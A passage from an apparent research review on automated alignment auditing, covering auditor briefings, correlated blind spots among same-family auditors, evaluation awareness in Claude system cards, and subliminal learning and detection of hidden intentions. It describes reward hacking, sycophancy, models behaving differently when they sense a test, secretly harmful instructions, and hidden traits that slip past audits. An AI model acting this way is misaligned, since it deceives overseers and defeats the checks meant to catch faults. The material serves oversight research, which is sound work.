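| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
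| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing itself | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Across all four pairs, the transcripts multiplied the odds of a higher score by almost 25 and the codebase cut them to about a quarter. If an audit had a 20% chance of scoring above a given level, the transcripts would raise that chance to about 86%, and the codebase would lower it to about 6%.

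The transcripts explain little of the increase, because Slater and colleagues got most of the same effect by giving auditors only the abstract. The abstract describes tasks that a model can't pass honestly because the tests contradict the instructions, which is a ready-made idea for a scenario. The transcripts had no such effect in Kissane and colleagues' version of the reward-hacking test, and a library of codebases lowered scores in three of the four pairs.

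The codebase may have restricted the auditor's choice of scenarios, or its realism may have made the target behave better. In the main experiment, the codebase clearly lowered the scores and made the scenarios noticeably more realistic only when Grok was the auditor. This fits the second explanation, but GPT-5.6's audits are a poor test because their scores were already close to the minimum.

Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on sycophancy or harmful compliance. With GPT-5.6 as the auditor, for example, the codebase lowered DeepSeek's sycophancy score from 5.7 to 4.1 but raised Grok's from 3.4 to 5.0. GPT-5.6 refused to run many of the audits for harmful compliance, so the analysis of that behaviour covers only the audits that Grok ran.

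The study shows that an auditor can have the right hypothesis and still find little support for it. Without the abstract, GPT-5.6 would have had little reason to suspect Grok of reward hacking. An auditor could therefore test each hypothesis under several briefings before rejecting it. The study doesn't show whether a briefing changes which hypotheses auditors propose, because these auditors knew what to look for.

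### Searching in what remains unexplained

Once an auditor has found a strong effect, it may keep finding the same effect in other words. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduces HypAgent, an agent that looks for the causes of an outcome in a large table of data, such as what makes customers buy. The researchers, at Virginia Tech and Amazon, designed it to remove what it has already explained before it searches again. Each round has four steps:

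1. A language model proposes variables that might affect the outcome.
2. A program measures what share of the variation in the outcome each variable explains, and keeps the best one.
3. The model queries the data to work out the size of the effect and the conditions under which it occurs, and checks whether another variable is responsible.
4. The program predicts the outcome from all the hypotheses accepted so far and subtracts the prediction. The next round tries to explain the remainder.

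The same steps could apply to an audit. Suppose a target scores products from 0 to 10. It starts at 3, adds 4 if the product belongs to a certain brand and adds 1 if the user is a child. The two conditions are independent, and each holds in half of the conversations. The brand's slogan appears whenever the product belongs to the brand.

| Candidate explanation | Share of variation explained at first | Share of the remainder, after subtracting the brand effect |
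|---|---|---|
| The brand | 94% | 0% |
| The slogan | 94% | 0% |
| The user is a child | 6% | 100% |

At first, the effect of the user's age is so small that an auditor might ignore it. After the subtraction, only that effect remains, and the slogan no longer looks like a new discovery.

The researchers tested HypAgent on 15 artificial datasets with 351 planted causes. Precision is the share of its hypotheses that were correct, recall is the share of planted causes it found, and F1 combines the two.

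| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypAgent | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| HypAgent without subtraction | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| HypAgent without step 3 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Language model that can't run code | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Without subtraction, HypAgent produced 69% more duplicates and did no better than Claude Code. Step 3 mattered even more. When HypAgent missed a planted cause, 69% of the time it had found a relevant variable but got the form or size of the effect wrong. AuditBench's agents made a similar mistake when they read about a target's rising enthusiasm and called it sycophancy.

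The benchmark may overstate how well the method works, because one Claude model proposed the causes to plant and another proposed the hypotheses. HypAgent also starts with a table whose columns include the relevant variables, while an auditor has to decide what to measure. If nobody records the user's age, the remainder shows that something is missing but not what. A language model could suggest the missing measurement, as in ALGAE.

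Subtraction also requires each hypothesis to predict a number. The hypothesis "it favours this brand" can do that, but "it wants users to become attached to it" can do so only with a model of how that goal would affect each answer.

A wrong hypothesis can also hide the right one. If the auditor accepted the slogan as the cause and subtracted its effect, nothing would be left for the brand to explain. Similarly, an auditor who accepts "it flatters users" may subtract the behaviour that was evidence of a deeper goal, such as making users come back. To avoid ruling out that goal, the auditor would need to test for it in a situation where flattery drives users away.

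## How much an auditor misses when it resembles its target

Models from one developer share much of their training data and often a base model, so an auditor may have the same biases as its target. This resemblance can help because an auditor that works like its target may guess the target's reasons correctly, as people often do with each other. It becomes a problem when the auditor shares the bias it is supposed to find.

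### Where a shared bias can slip through

If a target gives in to users who are wrong and its auditor has the same tendency, the audit can fail at any of five stages.

| Stage | What goes wrong | Evidence about same-family auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | The auditor takes giving in for ordinary politeness and never suggests it as a fault | Borrowed from code review, and mixed |
| Testing | The auditor writes tests in which the users happen to be right | One direct comparison, which found no such effect |
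| Judging | The judge approves a wrong answer because it would have given the same one | Borrowed from exam questions |
| Counting votes | Five copies approve the answer, and a researcher counts five witnesses | Borrowed from panels of judges |
| Explaining | The auditor decides that the target wants to spare users' feelings, because that would be its own reason | None |

Auditing games can't fill most of these gaps, because the researchers plant a goal in the target and not in the auditor. A direct test would be to train the same bias into both the target and the auditor, then repeat the audit with an auditor that lacks it. Neither Anthropic's games nor AuditBench included this test.

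The one direct comparison, from Slater and colleagues' reward-hacking audits, concerns the tests an auditor runs. Grok 4.5 drew out clearer examples when it audited itself than GPT-5.6 did when it audited Grok. Grok also did better than GPT-5.6 when auditing DeepSeek, so it may simply be a more forceful auditor, but there was no sign that its self-audit was weaker. However, the instructions named the fault, so Grok didn't have to recognise it unprompted.

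For the last stage, there is evidence that the models used in a test can distort what researchers conclude about the target, but no evidence that models related to the target distort it more. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (Bronder, 2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.2 played a text adventure while Claude Haiku 4.5 translated its messages into game commands. The player once wrote "But I do not halt yet", but the log recorded a halt, with the quest declared complete at 75% confidence. Haiku also narrated the game, and 407 of its 5,181 descriptions of the player's remaining budget contradicted the true figure, nearly always by making it look smaller. A player that seems anxious about running out may therefore only be responding to the narrator. Haiku and GLM come from different developers, so these errors don't show what effect family resemblance would have.

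### What a second opinion is worth

If two auditors each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses are independent, both miss it with probability p². Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, add the correlation ρ between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when the two auditors always miss the same faults:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

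The second term, the covariance, measures how much more often the auditors miss a fault together than they would by chance. The results for p = 0.2 are as follows.

| Correlation ρ | Both miss | Chance that the second auditor catches a fault the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0% |

Adding more auditors soon stops helping. If every pair among n auditors has correlation ρ, their average verdict is only as reliable as that of

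n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent auditors. At ρ = 0.5, two copies are worth 1.33 opinions, ten are worth 1.82 and a hundred are worth 1.98, so any number of copies is worth at most two.

Using models from different developers may not solve this. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the formula to an earlier experiment in which nine judge models from seven families carried about as much information as two independent votes. That implies a correlation of about 0.44. The judges were scoring generated text, so the correlation between auditors might differ. People also make correlated mistakes. In a classic experiment the paper cites, 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for everyone.

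The limit of two opinions applies to the average verdict, not to the chance that every auditor misses a fault. That chance matters more when a single warning would be enough, and it depends on why the misses are correlated. Some faults may be invisible to every copy, while each copy misses the other faults independently. Or faults may range smoothly from easy to hard to detect. Both patterns can produce the same results for pairs of copies, as the next table shows for p = 0.2 and, in the last two columns, ρ = 0.5.

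| Auditors | All miss, if independent | All miss, if some faults are invisible to every copy | All miss, if difficulty varies smoothly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 11.2% | 8.8% |
| 10 | almost never | 11.1% | 3.4% |

In the third column, the copies miss 11.1% of faults however many take part, while in the fourth, the share missed keeps falling as copies are added. Researchers who compare auditors only in pairs can't tell which case applies, so Ghanem and Al-Bander say that measuring the shared blind spot requires panels of three or more.

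They also estimate what an ordinary internal audit would achieve if a company used a second model from the target's own family. The second model would catch 9.9% of the faults the target missed in its own work, and 5.9% would be reported, since staff don't report everything. But these figures follow from assumptions, mainly that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses share a cause with the target's. Varying the two main assumptions gives results from 2.0% to 15.7% in place of the 5.9%.

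### How alike models' mistakes are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity on multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree often just because both are right, so their measure, CAPA (short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

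Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. For one question this is Σ p₁(o)·p₂(o), summed over the options o, and the measure averages it over all questions. Chance agreement is

p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (m − 1)

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and m is the number of options. The first term covers agreement on the right answer. The second covers agreement on a wrong one, assuming that models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options.

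For example, two models that are always certain of their answers and each get 80% of four-option questions right have a chance agreement of 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3%.

| How their mistakes relate | Observed agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions, same wrong answers | 100% | 1 |
| Same questions, always different wrong answers | 80% | 0.42 |
| Unrelated | 65.3% | 0 |
| Never on the same question | 60% | −0.15 |

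An older measure, error consistency, gives the first two rows the same score because it depends only on whether each model was right. But in an audit, a judge with the same wrong answer as the target would approve the target's answer, while a judge with a different wrong answer would still reject it.

The researchers then tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. They put 8,707 hard exam questions to 39 models, once with multiple-choice options and once without. Nine judge models marked the free-form answers right or wrong without seeing the correct ones. Judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble good judges and also deserve higher marks. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example,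 a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model scored 41%.

This could happen without favouritism, because a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own answers and so passes any wrong answer that it would also give. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Proving the cause would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

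They also compared 130 models from a public leaderboard, matching each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and differences in question difficulty explained little of it. If it continues, choosing an auditor from another developer will give less protection as models improve. But these models date from early 2025 or before, and answering a multiple-choice question is quite unlike auditing, where the auditor has to think of the answer. Similarity between models' open-ended answers is harder to interpret, as the dispute over metaphors for time shows.

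### Relatives and outsiders as auditors

Two experiments compared auditors from the target's family with auditors from outside it. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-72B exam questions with a misleading cue, such as a remark that experts recommend option B. A second model, the auditor, then saw the same question and cue, along with Qwen's reasoning and answer, and gave the final answer. It was not told to look for bias. The researchers tried five auditors from other families, and for the same-family comparison they had Qwen2.5-72B check the work of a smaller Qwen model. The table shows the share of final answers that were correct, and its last column averages the results for all five outside auditors.

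| Misleading cue | Qwen-72B alone | Same-family check | GPT-4o checks | Kimi-K2.5 checks | Average outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people chose this option | 83.0% | 83.5% | 88.7% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Experts recommend it | 66.5% | 74.0% | 82.8% | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| An irrelevant remark mentions it | 95.5% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 80.5% | 87.4% |
| The user thinks it is right | 65.5% | 72.5% | 64.0% | 71.5% | 75.2% |

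When the cue was the experts' recommendation, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 74.0% with the same-family check and to 82.8% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o also beat the same-family check on two of the other three cues, though neither beat Qwen alone on the irrelevant remark. Wang and colleagues conclude that an auditor should come from another family, and that the best choice depends on the bias.

The last column supports only the second half of that conclusion. An outside auditor picked at random would have done worse than the same-family check on three of the four cues. The most striking failure was Kimi, which scored higher than any other model on the "most people" cue when answering alone, with 87.5% correct, but brought the final accuracy down to 40.0% as an auditor. It must have overturned many correct answers, unless the program failed to read its output correctly.

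Being different did not make a model a good auditor either. The researchers compared how the models behave on five prompts, and Kimi differed most from the others. GPT-4o, the most successful auditor on three cues, is from a different family than Qwen but behaved about as similarly to it as models of one family do to each other. However, a comparison on five prompts is only weak evidence of how similar models are.

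The same-family result is hard to interpret because the model under audit was smaller than in the other tests. Flaws in its reasoning may have been easier to spot, or its wrong answers may have misled the auditor. Having Qwen2.5-72B check its own reasoning would have been a closer comparison. Each figure also comes from only 200 questions, so a gap of a few points could be due to chance.

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) studied code review, where the auditor has to find the fault itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python programs. Of these, 110 passed the tests the model could see but failed hidden ones, and Dong compared them with 150 that passed both. Each auditor read every program eight times and could mark any problem as either serious enough to block the program or advisory.

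GPT-5.6 Terra blocked 33 of the 110 faulty programs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than Haiku from the same developer, blocked 4. The rest of the results differ from this comparison, which on its own looks like strong evidence against same-family auditing.

| Programs | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, blocked | 30.0% | 3.6% |
| Correct, blocked | 16.0% | 3.3% |
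| Faulty, any criticism | 34.5% | 59.1% |
| Correct, any criticism | 19.3% | 34.0% |

Sonnet blocked far fewer programs of either kind. When Dong counted every criticism, including advice, Sonnet flagged more faulty programs than GPT-5.6 did. So Sonnet raised plenty of objections but rarely rated them serious enough to block a program. Dong didn't check the content of these objections, so some may have been unrelated to the hidden fault.

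The two models also ran under different settings. The software set Sonnet's randomness to zero, so its eight readings were nearly identical and gave it few new chances to find a fault. The gap was 10.1 percentage points after one reading and 26.4 after eight. Dong says that the comparison doesn't measure auditing ability.

In a further test, Haiku audited scientific programs that it had written itself. In the fairer of two versions of the task, Haiku flagged about 26% of faulty steps and 18% of correct ones, while GPT-5.6 flagged 73% and 36%, so Haiku was much worse at telling them apart. But Haiku also flagged 67 of 140 clean tables of scientific measurements, which no model had written, while GPT-5.6 flagged 4. Haiku may just be a weaker auditor, regardless of who wrote the work.

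To isolate the effect of family, researchers would need Claude and GPT models to each write programs and then audit both sets under the same settings. If each did worse on its own family's programs than on the other's, a general difference in skill or strictness could not explain the result.

### Measuring shared error from outside

A developer's name is only a rough guide to which errors two models share. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, express the sharing as a number, λ. They consider a developer who trains a model to please one judge and then checks its progress with another:

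reported gain = true gain + λ × (rise in score due to the first judge's bias)

λ is the share of the first judge's bias that the second judge also has, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Suppose a model's answers become more flattering but no better, and the first judge's scores rise by 10 points as a result. If λ is 0.6, the second judge's scores will rise by 6 points. New test questions won't correct this, because the error is in the judge.

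Model family doesn't determine λ, because judges from different families can share a bias, and a model auditing itself can share less of its own bias when the prompt changes. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while the accuracy of those answers stayed the same. Judges from other families also accepted the wrong answers.

To estimate λ, a researcher needs a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as a program that checks the answers, a panel of experts whose agreement is known, or a fixed set of labelled cases. For a claim like "it gives in to users who are wrong", people could label a few hundred answers and compare the labels with the judge's. A reference for "it wants users to depend on it" is harder to find, since experts may disagree about what counts as evidence.

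The same paper shows the value of such a check. A language model helped the researchers classify how 114 studies had tested their claims. A person then classified 30 of the studies without seeing the model's answers. The person and the model disagreed 177 times, and a third reader, who didn't know which answers were the model's, sided with the person in 174 cases.

A reference can also miss errors. Dong tested a program that checks whether the numbers in a scientific report match the results file and the log. It caught all 49 mismatches but none of the 25 false results that were the same in all three places. The GPT-5.6 auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the right answer from the code.

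An auditor from the same model family as its target can still be useful. In Bronder's study, fresh copies of Claude Fable 5 reviewed the work of a lead analyst from the same family and twice overturned its claims. In one case, the lead had said a control condition was clean after reading only some of the turns, and a copy that read every turn found a problem the lead had missed. Even so, Bronder had models from another family recount the main results.

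Something similar happened in Dong's studies, which Claude designed and ran under Dong's direction and GPT-6 Astra reviewed. In one study, a mistake by Claude led auditors to read the wrong program 384 times. The automated checks and the reviewers missed the mistake, and Claude found it while looking through a results sheet.

These were slips, such as reading too little or using the wrong file, and a fresh copy has no particular reason to repeat them. But every copy shares the beliefs and preferences that came from training. The correlation between two auditors therefore depends on the kind of fault, and a single overall figure can overstate how reliably copies catch shared biases and understate how reliably they catch slips.

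### Claude as the auditor of Claude

Anthropic uses its own models to audit new versions of Claude before release. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method, each new model goes through 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios. An investigator model writes the target's instructions, plays the user and invents the results of any tools the target calls. It can also write the beginning of the target's answer or go back and try a different approach. A separate judge model then scores the target on about 30 kinds of behaviour.

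People write the scenarios, which makes the search partly independent of Claude's ideas. But the scenarios and the 30 scores act as a list of candidate faults, as Petri's seeds did in AuditBench. Claude models also still conduct and judge the conversations.

The audit can produce unwelcome results. In its September 2026 system card, the report published alongside a new model, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour than an Opus model. Such comparisons can reveal a change from one version to the next, but they are much less useful for finding a fault that every version has and the judge approves, because such a fault does not affect the difference between their scores. The April 2026 card for Mythos Preview also lists external comparisons as part of the audit. If a Claude judge scores Claude against other developers' models, the preference for similar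 models that Goel and colleagues measured could benefit Claude.

Anthropic's June 2026 card adds a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". A fresh copy of Claude can detect an omission or an overstatement, as the copies did in Bronder's study. But its review adds little for detecting a bias that all Claude models share, since ρ may be close to 1.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two newest models as one underlying model with different safeguards. Their system card reports how often the target's awareness of being tested influenced what it did. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model's internal activity links the awareness to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for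 Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique by cheema (2026), who credits Anthropic with measuring test awareness and acknowledging that it lowers confidence in the safety results. But cheema objects that the card's wording leaves the true frequency unclear, and that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the audit makes the model look safer than it is, or by how much. Anthropic could run the same scenarios with and without signs of a test and report the difference.

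The 43% also depends on the judge's accuracy. A judge that itself tends to suspect tests may wrongly attribute the same suspicion to the target, which is the failure at the explaining stage. Suppose the judge reported awareness in 90% of the transcripts that had it and in 30% of those that didn't. Feng and colleagues' formula would then give a true rate of about 22%.

Anthropic also uses checks from outside the company. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a walk-through of the 5.2 card, lists a report on the model's capabilities by METR, an independent evaluator. The June card describes outside attacks on the model and a bug bounty, which pays people who find weaknesses. Tests of ability and security often have a clear outcome, such as whether an attack worked, so they depend less on a judge's opinion than tests for a bias that Claude models rate as normal, which have no such outcome.

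Outsiders have also reviewed the system cards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how open and verifiable the reporting was but did not test the models. To find out what Claude's judges miss, outsiders would need the audit transcripts so that people and unrelated models could score the same conversations.

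## A hidden intention that the generating model cannot recognise

An auditor from the target's model family may share its blind spots, but it may also contain information about the target that questioning the auditor doesn't reveal. The evidence for this comes from work on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seem unrelated to the trait.

### Owls in lists of numbers

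Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, describe the usual experiment:

1. A system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, tells a teacher model that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything else.
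3. A student model trains on these lists without seeing the system prompt.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often ends up naming owls far more than it did before. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a student whose teacher loves cats answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Misaligned behaviour can spread in the same way, and filtering out every mention of the trait doesn't prevent it.

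Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly between copies of one model. They proved that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small training step on the teacher's output can't move the student away from the teacher and usually moves it closer, whatever the output is about. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested whether a shared starting point is necessary. They trained students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and control students on numbers from unbiased teachers. The table counts a run as a clear transfer if the student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did.

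| Teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can pass between different models, but usually much more weakly than between copies of the same model. Some of the strongest of these transfers came after long training that damaged the student's language ability. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of its text, copies of the same model had no consistent advantage. The effect also appeared when the researchers trained all of a model's weights, so it doesn't depend on LoRA, a method that uses less compute by training only small added matrices.

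### Scoring an answer under each suspicion

If a student can learn a trait from the numbers, they must contain some trace of it. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tried to read that trace with a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no training as an assistant. The method is called persona-header likelihood evaluation. The base model receives a one-paragraph description of an assistant, a user's question and the answer under investigation, and a program calculates how probable the model finds the answer. The program then repeats this with a different description. The score is

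Λ = log P(answer | question, description A) − log P(answer | question, description B)

A positive score favours A. These are the likelihoods from Bayes' rule, with a language model in place of the planner in Block Words. The program adds the scores of 30 answers to different questions.

Suppose instruction A describes an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user, and instruction B describes one that secretly wants to be the user's closest friend. Amram prints two answers from a model given each instruction.

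| True instruction | First answer | Second answer | Sum | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.8 | 6.0 to 1 for harm |
| Friendship | −1.4 | −0.5 | −1.9 | 6.7 to 1 for friendship |

These answers are clearer than most, but a single one still usually reveals little. With more answers, the evidence for the true instruction grows in proportion to their number, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. Thirty answers therefore make the difference about five and a half times as clear as one.

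The ratios in the table overstate the evidence. Amram found that scores for this pair of descriptions should shrink to about 30% of their size, which turns 6.0 to 1 into about 1.7 to 1. An auditor can estimate the correction by giving the audited model each suspected instruction and scoring its answers. Corrections estimated on another model or another pair of descriptions were unreliable.

### Where the base model did better

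Amram measured success by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen set of answers from the first source scores higher than one from the second. If three harm sets score 5, 3 and 1 and two ordinary sets score 2 and 0, the harm set scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means sets from the second source tend to score higher.

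In the main test, Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, received a system prompt that gave it a secret desire to harm the user. The prompt also said there was no opportunity to do so and told the model to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model then answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after a cashier gives too much change. Amram removed answers with suspicious words, and another copy of Olmo removed any that didn't look like an ordinary assistant's reply. In separate tests that made harm easy, the model gave harmful answers 5.8% of the time both with and without the prompt.

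The base model separated these answers from answers Olmo gave without the prompt with an AUC of 0.94. Amram also showed both candidate system prompts to GPT-4.1 and the Olmo assistant and asked them which one had been used for each answer. GPT-4.1 scored 0.48, and Olmo, which had written the answers, scored 0.36.

The next table compares the base model with whichever of these two classifiers did better, using 30 answers each time.

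| Instructions to tell apart | Material | Base model | Better classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret harm or none | Text | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Secret harm or secret friendship | Text | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Love of owls or of trains | Numbers | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Love of owls or of eagles | Text | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Love of owls or of eagles | Numbers | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Love of owls or none | Text | 1.00 | 1.00 |
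| Secret harm or secret friendship | Numbers | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The advantage for owl and eagle numbers is small enough to be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper used this comparison as its main example, but the classifiers scored nearly as well once Amram showed them the two options in both orders. With owl and eagle text, the base model's score fell to 0.56 when the system prompts also forbade mentioning the animal, so it may have relied partly on related words or style. When given numbers, the base model couldn't tell the two secret intentions apart at all.

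Another caveat is that the 0.94 may partly reflect the base model detecting that Olmo had received some instruction, whatever its content. A description that mentioned only an unspecified hidden intention scored 0.95. It also separated owl-loving answers from ordinary ones perfectly, although the owl prompt contains nothing hidden. Telling secret harm from secret friendship is a stricter test, since both prompts have the same form. The AUC on that test was 0.88 with specific descriptions, but fell to 0.56 with descriptions that used only "harmful" and "benevolent". In a repeat of the experiment with Qwen models, the AUC with these less specific descriptions was 0.79.

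### Reading another family's answers

A base model from another family could also detect the trace. Qwen's base model distinguished Olmo's secret-harm answers from its ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.82, and Olmo's base model did about as well on Qwen's answers as Qwen's own base model did. The assistant versions did worse when Amram used them to calculate the probabilities, even with the exact system prompts. Qwen's scored 0.61 on Olmo's answers, and Olmo's scored 0.73 on Qwen's. Olmo's base model scored only 0.68 when distinguishing secret harm from secret friendship in Qwen's answers, hardly better than its assistant version.

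This is surprising if the trace consists of accidental quirks of one model. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added the same random noise to the weights of a teacher and its student. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. If the teacher's numbers reflected meaningful associations, such as more nines because cats have nine lives, the noise should have weakened the transfer. They conclude that meaningless structure plays a key role, though not necessarily the only one.

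Both results can hold if part of the trace is common to many models. Amram suggests that a small common part is enough to read the trace, because it adds up over many answers, but that changing a student's behaviour takes more. Consistent with this, students that Amram trained on the secret-harm answers were no more harmful than control students, yet the base model could tell the two groups' answers apart with an AUC of 0.94.

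### What a model encodes and what it reports

The gap is clearest within the Olmo assistant. Amram gave it each of the two system prompts and calculated the probability it assigned to an answer under each. This separated secret-harm answers from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.97 from a single answer. When Amram showed the same model both prompts and asked which one had produced the answer, it scored 0.36 even with thirty answers. The model's probabilities contained information that direct questioning did not reveal. How an auditor queries a model can therefore matter as much as which model it is, and a closely related model that fails as a judge may still be useful for calculating probabilities.

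The classifiers had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first, so other questions might have produced better results. They may also have detected more than their scores suggest. The two classifiers had AUCs of 0.02 and 0.21 when separating numbers generated by an owl-loving model from ordinary ones. An AUC of 0.02 means nearly perfect separation with the labels reversed. A few labelled examples would have corrected the reversal, but an auditor of an unknown model has none.

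Amram treats the results as evidence for the persona selection model, which researchers at Anthropic set out in 2026. It holds that assistant training selects and refines a character that the base model has already learned from its training text. If so, the base model may recognise the writing of a secretly hostile character even when the assistant can't. The Anthropic researchers are unsure how complete this account is. Amram also suggests that a base model would be harder to turn into a dishonest auditor, since it only supplies probabilities, but calls this speculative.

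The biggest limitation for an audit is that all these intentions came from system prompts. A goal that develops in training may leave a different trace, or no trace that a base model can read. Amram cites an experiment in which auditors who could only question a model mostly failed to find a narrow secret loyalty that researchers had trained into it.

The method also needs a written list of suspected intentions. Given thirty answers and six possible prompts, the base model picked the right prompt 56% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. Amram had to leave out any description of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, because the base model picked it for every assistant's answers. If the true intention is missing from the list, the method still picks whichever description fits best, as in the tea-and-coffee example.

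### Getting the hypothesis from the data

Hu and colleagues developed SALVE, a method that proposes descriptions without a list of candidates. It puts a sequence of adjustable vectors in place of the system prompt and tunes them to make the numbers as probable as possible under the model that wrote them. The same model then puts these vectors into words, one sentence at a time, and SALVE keeps the wordings that best predict the numbers. SALVE named the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs. GPT-5.4-mini, which proposed prompts and was shown how well each one scored, never named the animal. For a cat-loving teacher, it suggested "You are a strict numeric puzzle solver". SALVE requires access to the weights of the model that wrote the numbers.

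Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for the trait in the student's weights instead. They train copies of a student on several datasets from one teacher, such as code, stories and numbers. The trait should change the weights by a similar amount each time, while the changes from task skills should vary. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 along the trait's direction and by 5, 1 and 3 along the direction of a coding skill. The skill has the larger average, 3 compared with 1. But dividing each average by the variance of its three values gives 150 for the trait and about 1.1 for the skill, so the trait now ranks higher. When the researchers exaggerated the direction they had found, the model began to mention the hidden animal in answers about other subjects. The method always returns some direction, so a person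 has to judge whether it is a trait.

Even a good reading of a student may identify a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the teacher's own. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher one of 30 traits, such as a favourite colour, and measured how much each student's preference for each of the 30 rose. In 678 of 900 tests, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald.

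### Traits that show and traits that hide

The kind of trait also affects how easily an auditor can find it in the finished student. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) first studied preferences for a single word, such as "seven". The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, with "seven" left out of the training signal. The teacher also raised the probabilities of related words such as "eight" and "nine". Because the model represents these words and "seven" similarly, learning to favour them made the student favour "seven" too.

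Such a trait is easy to find afterwards, because the favoured word is unusually probable in the student's output. Madl compared each student with others trained without the trait and looked for the words whose probability had risen most. This method detected the trait with an AUC above 0.99 in two model families, and the favoured word was among the top five for all 32 students tested.

Conditional behaviour was much harder to find. Madl trained a teacher to agree with users' factual claims whether or not they were true. The student acquired 63% of this effect, although Madl had removed words of agreement and correction from the training signal. The training prompts still contained factual claims, so the data were more closely related to the trait than lists of numbers would be. None of the four audits Madl tried found the behaviour. The word scan flagged something unusual, but removing the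 flagged words didn't change the behaviour, because it didn't depend on any one word.

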